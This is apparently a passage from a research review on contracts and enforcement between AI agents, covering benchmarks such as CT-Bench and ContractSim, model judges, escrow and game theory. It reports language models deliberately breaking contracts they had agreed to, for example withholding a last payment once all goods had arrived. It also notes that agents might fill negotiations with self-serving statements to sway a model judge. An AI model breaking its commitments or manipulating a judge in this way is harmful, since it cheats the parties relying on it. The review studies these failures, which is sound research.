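CoopEval tested contracts under favourable conditions. The program always correctly identified who had made which move and always collected the payment. Sajja and colleagues found that models often broke contracts they had to carry out themselves. CoopEval's games were also small, and models could recognise them despite the neutral labels. In a published example, Gemini immediately identified "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the payoffs. The models did best in that game, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this may be partly because it appears often in training data.

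*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested several of the same mechanisms in a larger setting, and contracts did much worse. Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. They bartered with their neighbours for 200 rounds and could take a partner's goods without delivering their own. Ng and Shen gradually added programs that always cheated. Over the whole run, the honest agents earned an average of 1,556 points with mediators, 1,209 when they could only talk and 1,130 with contracts.

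These contracts worked differently from CoopEval's. Two agents agreed on a delivery, and an agent that failed to deliver paid the other 6 points. Each deal needed its own proposal and signature, and the agents completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk. They also had less need for contracts, because they met the same neighbours repeatedly and remembered who had cheated. They could therefore trade profitably without a formal agreement, and those that would have delivered anyway gained nothing from signing.

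Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so the 7% difference between contracts and talk alone could be chance. The fall in trade is harder to attribute to chance. CoopEval's players negotiated one contract for one move and lost no points by negotiating. In Ng and Shen's market, agents spent time and attention on contracts and made fewer trades as a result, which is the kind of bargaining cost that Coase warned about.

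## Contracts carried out by a program or an outside judge

In CoopEval, a program collected the payments, but the players still chose their own moves. Under a self-executing contract, the parties lose that choice once they have agreed, because a program carries out the promised act or blocks the forbidden one. A player that cooperates under a payment contract may be responding to its incentives. But when a program takes a promised chip from a player, the result shows that the enforcement works and gives little evidence of whether the player would have handed over the chip by choice.

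Self-executing contracts suit AI agents partly because courts have little power over such agents. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that nobody can sue an agent, and that an agent faces no meaningful consequence for breach beyond termination. A smart contract can hold the money in escrow, as a third party would, until the agreed conditions are met, which makes it "the agreement, the escrow agent, and the court system" at once. The same technology can also automate threats, as in the blockchain attacks described earlier.

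### A board game with three kinds of contract

Wyse and colleagues compared several forms of contract in CT-Bench, a benchmark based on the board game Colored Trails. Two players, Red and Blue, start in the top-left corner of a four-by-four board and try to reach the bottom-right corner. Seven squares are red, seven are blue, and the start and goal are green. Moving onto a square costs one chip of its colour. Each player begins with 14 chips of their own colour and two green chips.

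A player who reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player who doesn't scores nothing. The shortest route takes six moves, so if both players take a route that short, they spend 12 of their 32 chips and score 140 points together, no matter which of them supplies the chips.

The benchmark has 80 boards of three types. On the 20 independent boards, each player can reach the goal with its own chips. On the 20 mutually dependent boards, each player needs exactly two chips from the other. On the 40 asymmetric boards, Red can reach the goal alone, but Blue needs at least one red chip.

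In the main version of the game, players cannot swap chips directly. Instead, they make "pay for partner" deals, in which each promises to pay for a certain number of the other's moves. These promises are not binding. A player can refuse when payment is due, or it may have no suitable chip left. A player that has already secured its own route has little reason to pay, like Hume's farmer once his own crops are in.

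Six models from 2025 (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen3 models) each played against a copy of themselves. They were told to be selfish and were given the best route for each player, so that the game would test bargaining more than route-finding. GPT-4.1 played five games for each combination of board and contract, and the other models played one.

Before the first move, the players had up to eight turns to negotiate a contract. Wyse and colleagues tested three kinds:

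- **Coded squares.** The players agree on squares where one will pay for the other. A judge model turns the conversation into a list, which both players must approve. A program then takes the chip whenever a player steps on a listed square.
- **Judged squares.** The players negotiate over squares in the same way, but nobody draws up a list. At each move, the judge model reads the whole negotiation and decides whether the agreement covers it. If it does, the program takes the partner's chip.
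- **Points.** Each player promises the other between 0 and 20 points if it reaches the goal. A program transfers the points at the end, but players can still break their pay-for-partner promises.

The points contract is a payment contract. A chip is worth 5 points to a player that finishes, so a player that uses k chips on its partner's moves gives up 5k points. If the partner can finish only with this help, helping is worthwhile when the partner has promised more than 5k points. With a limit of 20 points, the helper can gain by helping with up to three squares and can only break even on four.

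On a mutually dependent board, each player has to help with two squares, so the promised payment must exceed 10 points. In one published negotiation, GPT-4.1 proposed 10 points each as a fair contract. That only covers the cost of the two chips, so a player gains nothing from helping except any help it gets in return. Once a player has given up the first chip, however, giving up the second costs 5 points and earns 10.

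The bargaining can be much more one-sided on an asymmetric board. In another published negotiation, Red asked for 20 points in return for one red chip, Blue offered 5, and they settled on 18. If both then took a shortest route, Red would score 83 and Blue 57. Without a deal, Red would score 70 and Blue nothing.

### What the contracts changed

The table gives averages over all six models and all 80 boards. Joint reward is a share of the maximum of 140.

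| | No contract | Coded squares | Judged squares | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reward | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Both players finish | 60% | 79% | 57% | 62% |
| Pay-for-partner promises broken | 32% | 29% | 33% | 30% |
| Negotiations that end in a contract | – | 80% | 87% | 92% |

Only the coded contract clearly raised the joint reward. On mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with coded squares and 46% with judged squares.

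On asymmetric boards, the weaker player, Blue, scored 68% higher on average with coded squares than without a contract, while Red's average score did not change significantly. Red could have demanded more, but 49% of the coded contracts on these boards assigned the same number of squares to each player. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models failed to find better terms because they would have had to work out a contract and a new route together. Between 6% and 10% of the games with contracts on these boards left both players better off than they would have been alone, compared with none of the games without a contract.

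The results for Qwen3-30B, the smaller Qwen model, show that a contract can improve outcomes without making an agent more reliable, so good outcomes are weak evidence of an agent's inclinations. Without a contract, the model broke 94% of its pay-for-partner promises, and both copies finished in only 26% of games. With coded squares, both copies finished in 68% of games, but the model still broke 94% of the promises that the contract did not cover.

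Wyse and colleagues also paired Qwen3-30B with GPT-4.1 on mutually dependent boards. When GPT-4.1 moved first without a contract, Qwen3-30B kept none of its 31 promises and GPT-4.1 scored 0 on average. A points contract raised GPT-4.1's score only to 0.1, but coded squares raised it to 54. A payment helps only if the partner responds to it, whereas the program took the chips however Qwen3-30B responded.

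Points contracts reduced defection a little when it was most tempting. On some boards, both squares next to the goal are the same colour. If they are red, Blue needs a red chip just before the end, when Red may no longer need anything from Blue. The player in Red's position refused to give up the chip 30% of the time without a contract and 21% of the time with a points contract. A promise of more than 5 points should be enough to prevent a refusal at this stage, so either the models had promised too little or they did not follow their incentives.

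Many of the promises were lopsided. In 39% of cases on asymmetric boards, only one player stood to receive any points. Red always opened the negotiation and secured about 60% of the promised points, even on boards where the players were equally placed. In a further test with GPT-4.1 on asymmetric boards, Red negotiated a net gain of 12.9 points when the players could see each other's position, chips and best route, but only 5.1 when they could not.

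Contracts made less difference when players could swap chips directly. In this version, the joint reward was 0.81 without a contract, 0.84 with coded squares, 0.73 with judged squares and 0.82 with points. The coded contract added 0.03, compared with 0.12 in the main version. This fits the theory, because an immediate swap leaves no promise to break. On mutually dependent boards, the models reached 0.93 without a contract, and points raised this only to 0.95.

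### Why the judged contracts did worse

Wyse and colleagues checked 1,155 moves that the judge had approved as covered by a contract and found only 3 errors (0.26%). Each time, the judge had confused a square with a nearby one that the players had mentioned.

The players' own behaviour explains more of the gap. On mutually dependent boards, coded and judged contracts both covered about 2.6 squares per game, or 1.3 for each player. Each player needed two, so most pairs still had to make further deals. They proposed 3.0 pay-for-partner deals per game and accepted 1.4 under coded contracts, but proposed 1.4 and accepted 0.7 under judged ones. Models that declined to trade cited their contract as a reason 94% of the time under judged contracts and 74% under coded ones. They seem to have treated an incomplete agreement as if it met all their needs.

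The same thing happened when players could swap chips directly. On mutually dependent boards, trade volume was 3.28 with coded squares and 1.95 with judged squares. Joint reward with judged squares fell to 0.64, below the 0.93 that the models reached with no contract.

A list of squares may make gaps easier to notice, because a player can compare the list with its route. A negotiation also contains mistakes and withdrawn offers. In one published example, Red offered Blue a red chip for a blue square, and Blue rejected the offer and pointed out the error. Both players must approve the final list under a coded contract, but they approve no such summary under a judged one. The experiment therefore changed the form of the agreement as well as who applied it. I read the result more as evidence against leaving terms scattered through a conversation than as evidence against judges.

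The check of the judge also has a large gap, because it examined only approved moves. If the judge wrongly refused a move, the player had to use its own chip, and a player without one could be stranded with a score of zero. A judge that approved only the most obvious cases would make almost no errors on this check while denying players much of what they had agreed to. The number of covered squares was similar under both contracts, which suggests that wrong refusals were uncommon but is not a direct measure of them.

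Results were also less stable for judged contracts than for the others. When Wyse and colleagues increased GPT-4.1's games from one per board to five, the share of games in which both players finished changed by 10 percentage points with judged squares, but by about 3 or less with coded squares and points.

### Programs that check every action

In CT-Bench, the program only had to move chips. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) extends enforcement by a program to agents that spend money and handle documents. Its program, the Airlock, stands between an agent and its tools. Before each action, the agent must supply a formal proof that the action respects every term of the contract. The Airlock checks the proof and performs the action only if the proof is correct. Checking a proof is comparatively easy even when finding one is hard, so the trusted program can stay small.

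In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. One hotel pays the agency a commission, so the agent tries to book it. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock blocks the booking. The agent then requests a rating and gets a 5. It asks again and gets the same recorded 5, so it has to book elsewhere.

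The agency's fee of €300 sits in escrow. The agent can collect it only by proving that the hotels are booked and the visa has been granted, and the family cannot then withhold it. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the family gets the money back.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold whatever the agent's goals, even if somebody has hijacked it. The agent in the example still has an incentive to earn the commission. The guarantee depends on the Airlock working properly and on accurate descriptions of what each tool does. If a payment tool charged a fee that its description left out, the agent could prove that it was within budget and still overspend. Enforcement also cannot fix terms that fail to express what the parties wanted.

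A program may still need a judge, as it does for the hotel rating. No formula determines whether a hotel suits a family, so when the parties sign, they choose a language model and a prompt and agree to treat the model's verdict as the truth. Recording the verdict stops the agent from repeating the question to get a better answer, but the verdict may still be wrong.

### Facts that a judge cannot establish

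*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on economic and legal research into why contracts leave things out. Some facts are unobservable, and others are plain to the parties but too expensive for an enforcer to verify. Suppose one of Hume's farmers helps with the harvest but works half-heartedly. Both farmers know this, but a judge who sees the field a week later does not. A contract could pay for the amount harvested instead, but the helper would then lose money whenever the weather was bad.

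CT-Bench avoids this problem because the program records every chip and move. Some real arbitration limits it by accepting only certain kinds of case. In November 2025, AAA-ICDR (2025), an American arbitration organisation, introduced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone, with people overseeing the process.

A judge does not have to be perfect for a payment contract to work. Take the prisoner's dilemma with prison sentences, and suppose that a player pays the other an amount p if a judge finds that it defected. The judge is wrong about each player with probability e. A defector then pays with probability 1 − e and a cooperator with probability e, so defecting raises a player's expected payment by (1 − 2e)p. Cooperation is dominant if this is more than the 1 point that a player gains by defecting:

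(1 − 2e)p > 1

With a payment of 1.5, the contract works only if the judge is wrong less than one time in six. If the judge is wrong a quarter of the time, the payment must exceed 2. At an error rate of one half, no payment works, because the verdict no longer depends on what the player did. The same is true of a judge who has no evidence about the moves. Landis and Schwartzbach's escrow program, described earlier, has the same limit of one half.

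Raising the payment to make up for errors also lets a player profit more from a false finding against the other player, as mentioned earlier.

### Vague and missing terms

A judge may know all the facts and still not know what the contract requires. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably did not intend it to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but the terms include neither exception. People leave such gaps because they fail to foresee a case, because writing down every case costs too much, or because complicated terms lead to more disputes and more court errors. They may also leave a gap deliberately for an adjudicator to fill later with better information. In the formal model of Sajja and colleagues, a contract is incomplete if it allows several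 ways of complying or if circumstances make compliance impossible.

A single word can cause a dispute. On Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, over $200 million went into a market on whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Traders could all see the clothes but disagreed about whether they were a suit. Polymarket accepts a proposed result unless somebody puts up money to challenge it. If the dispute continues, holders of a digital token vote. Here, they decided that the outfit was not a suit, and some traders complained that the process was unfair.

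In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five language models with web access to decide 259 disputed Polymarket events. The models agreed with the final ruling between 71% and 90% of the time, though the voters who made those rulings may have been wrong. But when given only the rules of an event, the best of four models predicted whether it would be disputed with just 57% accuracy, where guessing would achieve 50%. Parties therefore cannot count on a model to find the terms likely to cause disputes before they sign. Wen and colleagues attribute most disputes to later events and conflicting reports, not to the wording of the rules.

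The way a question is phrased can also change a model's answer. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 138 scenarios based on real insurance contracts. In one, a policy covers car accessories while they are in the car, and the model has to decide whether this includes a navigation system. Each scenario came in nine versions, with changes such as asking "no or yes" instead of "yes or no" or swapping the order of the options. Slight changes like these could reverse the verdict, and the models' answers matched people's moderately at best. However, most of the models were small or are now old, and they had to answer without reasoning first.

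Newer models are more consistent, but they still disagree with one another. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models as judges of customer-support conversations in Korean. In 36 cases, the customer's situation fell under an exception to the rule, but the customer described it only indirectly. Depending on the model, 43% to 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading. Most of the models gave nearly the same verdicts when given the same request again. A party could therefore predict what a particular model would decide, so the choice of judge becomes one of the terms the parties bargain over.

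Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, are more optimistic. They removed a negotiated term from real contracts and asked language models, practising lawyers and lay people to work out what it had been. The models were right 88% of the time, the lawyers 59%, and the lay people about half the time, which was twice the rate expected by chance. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote other parts of a contract, the models' predictions shifted accordingly, so the models were not just reproducing standard terms.

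Arbel and Hoffman also respond to the criticism that models are unreliable judges. In an earlier study, Jonathan Choi reworded each of five legal disputes 2,000 times. By their calculation, GPT-4.1's verdict changed in at most 3% of the rewordings for two of the disputes, but in roughly 30% to 50% for two others. All five disputes came from unusually contested cases. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties who want to use a model should name it in a "choice of model" clause in the contract.

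In Arbel and Hoffman's experiment, the models were nearly perfect at recovering a missing term when it was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work. This limit matters for learning agents because an agreement between two of them about squares on a board, or about cleaning a river, has no established commercial practice to draw on. The experiment also removed terms that the parties had settled. If they had never agreed on a point, there would be no right answer to recover.

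### Parties that cannot pay

A correct ruling achieves little if the losing party cannot pay. In the prisoner's dilemma, a payment has to be above 1 to deter defection, so a player that owns only 0.8 still gains by defecting, whatever the contract specifies. In CT-Bench, a player that runs out of promised chips scores zero. This gives players a strong reason to keep enough in reserve, but if one does run out, its partner still doesn't get the missing chip.

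The usual remedy is to collect the money first. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that an agent put a stake into escrow before starting a task. The client has a fixed period to challenge the work and must put up a matching sum to do so. If a program cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides who gets the money. The matching sum discourages frivolous complaints, but it could also deter a client with a good case and little cash. An agent that cannot afford the stake could not take on the work, even if it would have done it honestly.

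Escrow also works only for harm that money can repair. If an agent sends a passport to the wrong address, a refund will not make the details secret again. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore want enforcement to prevent breaches rather than compensate for them.

### Parties that try to sway the judge

In CT-Bench, the judge read a negotiation that had ended before play began, and the players could not argue their case later, although both sides get a hearing in most disputes. Suttle and Lillis (*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, 2026) measured how much the quality of the advocate affects a model's decision. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the human judges had disagreed. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 model configurations acted as judges. Each advocate was equally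 likely to argue either side, so it would win half the time if the quality of its arguments made no difference.

The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. It won about 67% of the time when the judge was Gemini 3 Pro with a large reasoning budget, and about 90% when the judge was a DeepSeek chat model.

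Some influence is desirable, because a judge should listen to good arguments, and these cases had no agreed right answer. A low figure also does not prove that a judge is sound. No argument could persuade a judge that decided by tossing a coin, and Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some of the less persuadable models could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

The verdict on a contract between agents could come to depend on who argues better instead of who kept the agreement. A player with a much better advocate could then defect and expect to avoid the payment, while its partner might have to pay despite cooperating. Agents that know a judge will read their negotiation may also prepare for a dispute by filling it with statements that favour their own reading of the terms. Wyse and colleagues did not test this, and their low error rate comes from players who had not been told to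 mislead the judge.

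## Contracts that can be broken

The parties have little opportunity to break a contract that a program carries out, but most agreements give them more. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* distinguishes "hard" commitments, which remove some of a player's options, from "soft" ones, which only lower the payoff of some options. A player can break a soft commitment if it accepts the consequence, which may be a heavy penalty, a fee for leaving agreed in advance, or nothing at all.

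### How large a penalty must be

Suppose a party would gain g by breaking a contract. The penalty is P, and q is the probability that somebody detects the breach and collects the penalty. The party then expects to pay qP, so breach does not pay when

qP > g

For example, suppose a supplier has been paid in advance for goods that will cost it $60 to make, so it saves $60 by not delivering. To deter this, the penalty has to be above $80 if the customer could prove the breach and collect three times out of four, or above $120 if the customer would succeed only half the time.

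Suppose the supplier has only $70 that anyone could take from it. With a three in four chance of detection, it expects to lose at most $52.50 by breaking the contract, which is less than the $60 it saves. A $500 penalty in the contract would make no difference. The parties could raise the chance of detection to nine in ten, which would raise the expected loss to $63. They could also split the order into two deliveries that cost $30 each, with a separate advance for each. The supplier would then never save more than $30 by a single breach, and $70 is enough to deter that. This is Schelling's method of small instalments, with a penalty added.

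If the enforcer sometimes charges a party that kept its word, q has to be reduced by the probability of that mistake. This gives the previous section's condition for a fallible judge.

Some agents may break contracts because they expect q to be low. *Evolution of Coordination in Pairwise and Multi-player Interactions via Prior Commitments* (2020) models players who can give up a small amount of payoff to propose a commitment, and anyone who accepts and then breaks it has to compensate the other. Players using the "fake committer" strategy accept every proposal and then do the opposite of what they agreed, assuming they can escape the consequences. Legal disputes can also lower q. According to *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013), an agent can invoke many legal doctrines to avoid a preset penalty unless the penalty has a basis in legal theory.

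### Paying a set price to leave

Allowing a breach can be desirable, for example when a supplier receives a much better offer after signing, or a client finds somebody who will do the same work for far less. Sandholm and Lesser (1996), in *Advantages of a Leveled Commitment Contracting Protocol*, proposed contracts that either side can leave by paying the other a preset price. They called this leveled commitment because the price determines how committed each side is, from no commitment at a price of zero to a binding contract at a prohibitive price.

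*Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach* (Sandholm and Lesser, 2001) gives an example in which the option to break a contract makes a deal possible. A client wants a job done, and a supplier has time for one job. The client will later find one other supplier, who charges between $0 and $100, and the supplier will later find one other client, who pays between $0 and $110, with all amounts in each range equally likely. Neither can see the other's alternative. If they sign nothing, the client expects to pay $50 and the supplier expects to receive $55. No binding contract can suit both, because the client won't agree to pay more than $50 and the supplier won't accept less than $55.

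Suppose they instead agree on $52.50, and the client can leave by paying $30 and the supplier by paying $20. The supplier decides first. If it stays, the client will leave when its alternative costs less than $22.50, which happens 22.5% of the time. The supplier does best to leave when its alternative pays more than about $87, which happens about 21% of the time. On average, the client pays about $45.80 in total and the supplier receives about $61.70, which is better for both than having no contract.

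The gain comes when one side finds an unusually good alternative. If another client offers the supplier $100, the supplier leaves, pays the original client $20 and keeps $80. The original client then hires somebody else for $50 on average, so the job costs it about $30 instead of $52.50.

The supplier's threshold of $87 is surprisingly high. An offer of $80 would leave it with $60 after the penalty, more than the $52.50 in the contract. But if the supplier waits, the client may leave first. The supplier would then owe nothing, collect $30 and take the $80, for a total of $110. Since this happens 22.5% of the time, waiting is worth about $65 on average, so the supplier stays. Usually the client stays too, and the supplier is left with $52.50. The supplier's decision to stay also leaves the client worse off on average, because the client would have preferred to receive $20 and look elsewhere.

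When the client and supplier must decide at the same time, each needs a better alternative to leave than it would if it ignored the other's plans. With the same price but penalties of $26.25 for the client and $30 for the supplier, a client that ignored the supplier's plans would leave for any alternative below $26.25, but in equilibrium it leaves only for one below $20.50. The supplier leaves only for an alternative above $90.24, instead of $82.50. Sandholm and Zhou (1999) found in *Revenue Equivalence of Leveled Commitment Contracts* that the different procedures for leaving all produce the same expected welfare if the parties choose the best price and penalties for each one. This equivalence fails if the parties are not risk-neutral.

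Despite this waiting, Sandholm and Lesser prove that the best leveled contract is never worse than a binding one if the outside offers have known limits, because the parties can always set penalties so high that nobody leaves. Often they can do better. For example, suppose the client has some chance of finding an alternative that costs less than the supplier expects to earn elsewhere. Then for any binding contract, some leveled contract makes both parties better off.

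Parties could also prepare for change by listing future events and what each would require. Sandholm and Lesser object that the parties may not foresee every event, that the list grows quickly as events combine, and that a party may lie about an event only it observes. A leveled contract avoids these problems because a party can leave by paying a penalty, without having to prove why. However, the parties need a good idea of which offers are likely in order to set suitable penalties. If the client in the example could never leave, the supplier's penalty would have to be between $2.50 and about $34 for both to gain from signing.

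### Agreements with no penalty

When breaking an agreement carries no penalty, a party keeps it only if the promised action is already its best reply to what the others will do. Talking therefore cannot sustain cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, but it can help players choose among several equilibria. If two friends want to spend the evening together but prefer different events, going to either event together is an equilibrium. One message naming an event should be enough for them to coordinate, because the sender wants to be believed and has no reason to lie.

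Even an agreement to play an equilibrium may be uninformative, as Robert Aumann argued in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). He used this version of the stag hunt:

| | B forages | B hunts |
|---|---|---|
| **A forages** | 7, 7 | 8, 0 |
| **A hunts** | 0, 8 | 9, 9 |

Hunting together is an equilibrium and gives both players the most. But A should hunt only if it is more than 7/8 certain that B will hunt too. Suppose both promise to hunt. If A means to keep its promise, it wants B to hunt, because it then gets 9 instead of 0. If A plans to forage, it still wants B to hunt, because it then gets 8 instead of 7. A would make the same promise either way, so B learns nothing from it.

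Joseph Farrell replied that the order of A's decisions matters. If A has already chosen its move when it speaks, Aumann's argument is compelling. If A speaks first and expects B to believe it, A's best move is to hunt, as it promised.

Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, tested both orders of message and move on students in Barcelona. In three versions of the game, including one with Aumann's payoffs multiplied by ten, one player in each pair sent a written message about their intended move. When senders wrote the message before choosing a move, receivers who read a promise to hunt also hunted 94% of the time, and senders kept the promise equally often. Without messages, players hunted 35% of the time. When senders chose their move first, players hunted 52% of the time after a promise to hunt. Charness could not statistically distinguish this rate from the rate without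 messages.

These results support Farrell's reply, but messages do not always work so well. Charness reports that in a similar game by Clark, Kay and Sefton, where both players sent messages at the same time, players promised to hunt 81% of the time but hunted only 42% of the time. That was still more than the 19% without messages. In a prisoner's dilemma that Charness ran for comparison, 80% of messages promised cooperation but 90% of moves were defections, so people apparently do not keep a written promise just because they made it.

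### A supplier contract between language models

Many real contracts fall between these cases. Nobody outside the contract punishes a breach, but the other party can stop doing its part. Sajja and colleagues studied such contracts in ContractSim, a test in which two language models negotiate a supply agreement in ordinary English and no program enforces it.

In the main version, a customer orders pizza, pasta and soup from a catering supplier over 11 weeks. Six payment weeks alternate with five production weeks. The customer starts with $200, and its payoff is the money it has left plus the value of the food it receives. The supplier's payoff is its profit. In the harder settings, ingredient prices vary, some ingredients spoil and some of what the supplier orders never arrives. Only the supplier sees these problems, but both sides see every payment and delivery. They cannot renegotiate or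 talk after signing.

The three models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, all from mid-2026. Every pairing negotiated three times in each of six settings, and 159 of the 162 negotiations ended in a contract. Without randomness, the contracts were fairly efficient. In the hardest setting, only three of the nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average. Across all settings, about 15% of contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal. The models rarely added clauses for unexpected events unless the prompt encouraged them to. They also did worse than a simple program that started with an ambitious target, lowered it as the deadline approached and proposed random variations on the other side's last offer.

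To measure how well models perform a contract, Sajja and colleagues needed to know what a capable and cooperative party would do. They built three baseline programs:

- The **rational complier** makes as much as it can while keeping the contract. As a supplier, it works backwards from the last week and finds the most profitable order for every combination of stock, cash and prices. It considers only orders that leave at least a 95% chance of completing the contract, and if none does, it picks the safest.
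- The **rational exploiter** takes what it can from a party that always complies. A supplier of this kind delivers nothing, and a customer pays nothing.
- The **rational conditional complier** behaves like the complier until the other side breaks the contract, then stops performing.

The researchers generated 180 contracts of varying difficulty and ran 4,860 games with models and baseline programs. Because the contracts were ready-made and the partners were programmed, a model's poor negotiating could not affect its results. The table shows how the models did against the conditional complier. The breach rates count only games in which the model broke the contract first, while the payoffs and profits are averages over all games.

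| | Breach as customer | Customer's payoff | Breach as supplier | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 347 | 42% | 54 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 356 | 16% | 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 366 | 29% | 55 |
| Conditional complier | 0% | 344 | 3% | 49 |

GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract in 90% of its games as a customer, although it complied in 83% of the weeks before any breach by the supplier. It typically made every payment except the last, which it withheld after all the food had arrived. At that point the customer, like Hume's farmer once his own crops are in, has nothing left to lose, so P is zero and it gains whatever it doesn't pay.

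The models' advantage over the baseline comes from breaking contracts. When Sajja and colleagues removed the gains from breach, all three models did slightly worse than the conditional complier in both roles.

The incentive to breach can also arise much earlier, as in a sample contract from the study. The customer pays $62, $68, $12, $31, $1 and $6, and the supplier delivers two of each dish in every production week. At average prices, the ingredients for one week's delivery cost $24, even if none are lost. A supplier that completes the contract therefore receives $180, spends $120 and keeps at most about $60. If it stops after delivering once and collecting the second payment, it receives $130, spends $24 and keeps about $106. The customer can withhold the other four payments in response, but these total only $50, and the supplier would have to spend $96 to earn them. Smaller payments at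 the start would reduce the incentive to breach, but the supplier might then be unable to afford its ingredients.

In a published example, Claude followed this reasoning as a supplier. It made its deliveries until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of ingredients, then broke the contract because it judged that losing the payment would cost less than continuing.

### Whether the contracts were too hard to keep

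A supplier might miss a delivery because its tomatoes spoiled, so Sajja and colleagues checked whether difficulty explained the breaches. They compared contracts that a well-planned policy would complete between 55% and 95% of the time. The models broke the easier contracts about as often as the harder ones. Clauses that allowed substitutions, late deliveries or reduced payments made no clear difference either.

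Difficulty cannot explain the customers' breaches, because they only had to pay, and the baseline customer, which had the same money, never broke a contract first. Claude Opus 5.5 also classified the reasoning behind each first breach. Averaged over the three models, it classified 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate and the rest as misread terms, with no planning failures. These results exclude 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as a customer, which had no usable reasoning.

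The evidence is weaker for suppliers, because a contract that is easy for the baseline program may still be hard for a language model. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 89% of Claude Opus 5's breaches as a supplier to be deliberate, compared with 50% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 28% of Gemini's. Most of Gemini's breaches came from poor planning. Gemini earned less than the baseline as a supplier, so its breaches did not make it successful.

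The story around the contract also affected how often some models broke it. Sajja and colleagues rewrote one of the hardest catering settings as hotel cleaning and as AI hosting, keeping the structure but using larger sums of money. Averaged over both roles and all three kinds of partner, Claude broke the contract first in 32% of catering games, 44% of cleaning games and 57% of hosting games. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 58% to 63% and then 70%, while Gemini's stayed between 23% and 27%. A model's breach rate under one contract is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a different one.

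The models were better at protecting themselves. Against a partner that never performed, they stopped performing in at least 89% of the games where they had the chance to respond. Claude was sometimes slow to stop. As a supplier, it lost an average of $19.60 to customers who never paid, compared with $11.40 for Gemini and nothing for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Instructions and repeated dealing

In the main experiment, the models were instructed only to maximise their payoff. Sajja and colleagues then added one of two instructions to the prompt. One was to avoid being the first to break the contract, and to plan ahead so as not to be forced to break it. The other was a reminder that the game was repeated and that a model that broke a contract might lose future contracts with the same partner. Breach rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1% with these additions. Advice to plan for several possible outcomes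 had no significant effect, which is further evidence that many of the breaches were a choice.

When the models kept the contracts, the customers' payoffs fell towards the baseline and the suppliers' fell well below it. A likely reason is that the models plan less well than the baseline supplier and could no longer escape a bad week by breaking the contract. A company that wants its agent to earn as much as possible might therefore leave these instructions out.

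Real repeated dealing could make compliance profitable. Sajja and colleagues derive the condition for an endless series of contracts in which both sides always notice a breach and never cooperate again afterwards. Let R be a party's payoff when both comply, T its payoff from breaking the contract while the other complies, and P its payoff when neither performs. If it values each future contract at a fraction δ of the one before, compliance pays when

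δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

For a customer, P is the $200 it starts with. If T is GPT-5.6 Sol's average of 366 and R is the baseline's 344, δ only has to be about 0.13. So a customer that expected to need the supplier again would gain from withholding the last payment only if it cared very little about the future. But this depends on the supplier recognising the same customer next time, which is uncertain if the customer's owner can replace one agent with another.

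The experiment did not include any later contracts, so it shows only how models respond to being told that the game is repeated. They might respond differently to an actual partner who refuses to deal with them again.

Earlier research on Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and then reveal their moves simultaneously, did let agents punish each other. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), János Kramár and colleagues found that agents did better when they could agree on joint plans, but that this made them vulnerable to others that agreed to a plan and then broke it. Some agents tried to harm those that had broken an agreement, which greatly reduced the advantage of breaking one. The conditional complier in ContractSim can only stop performing, so it has no way to punish its partner after making its last delivery.

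### Whether a rational agent should keep a costly promise

In the usual theory, a rational agent chooses whatever is best for it at each point, so it breaks a promise as soon as breaking it is the better option. Sajja and colleagues draw on an alternative, the philosopher Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice. A resolute agent compares complete plans in advance, adopts the best one and carries it out, even if it could later gain by departing from the plan.

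In the trust game described earlier, suppose the investor can tell whether the second player plans to share the returns on an investment or keep them. A player that plans to keep the returns gets no investment and ends with 4, while one that plans to share ends with 10. Planning to share is therefore better, and a resolute player carries out that plan after receiving the investment.

One objection is that the second player acts after the investor has already invested. At that point, keeping the returns would give the second player 20 instead of 10, and sharing cannot make the investor any more likely to have invested. The argument shows that an agent benefits when others expect it to share, but not that sharing is the better choice once they have relied on that expectation.

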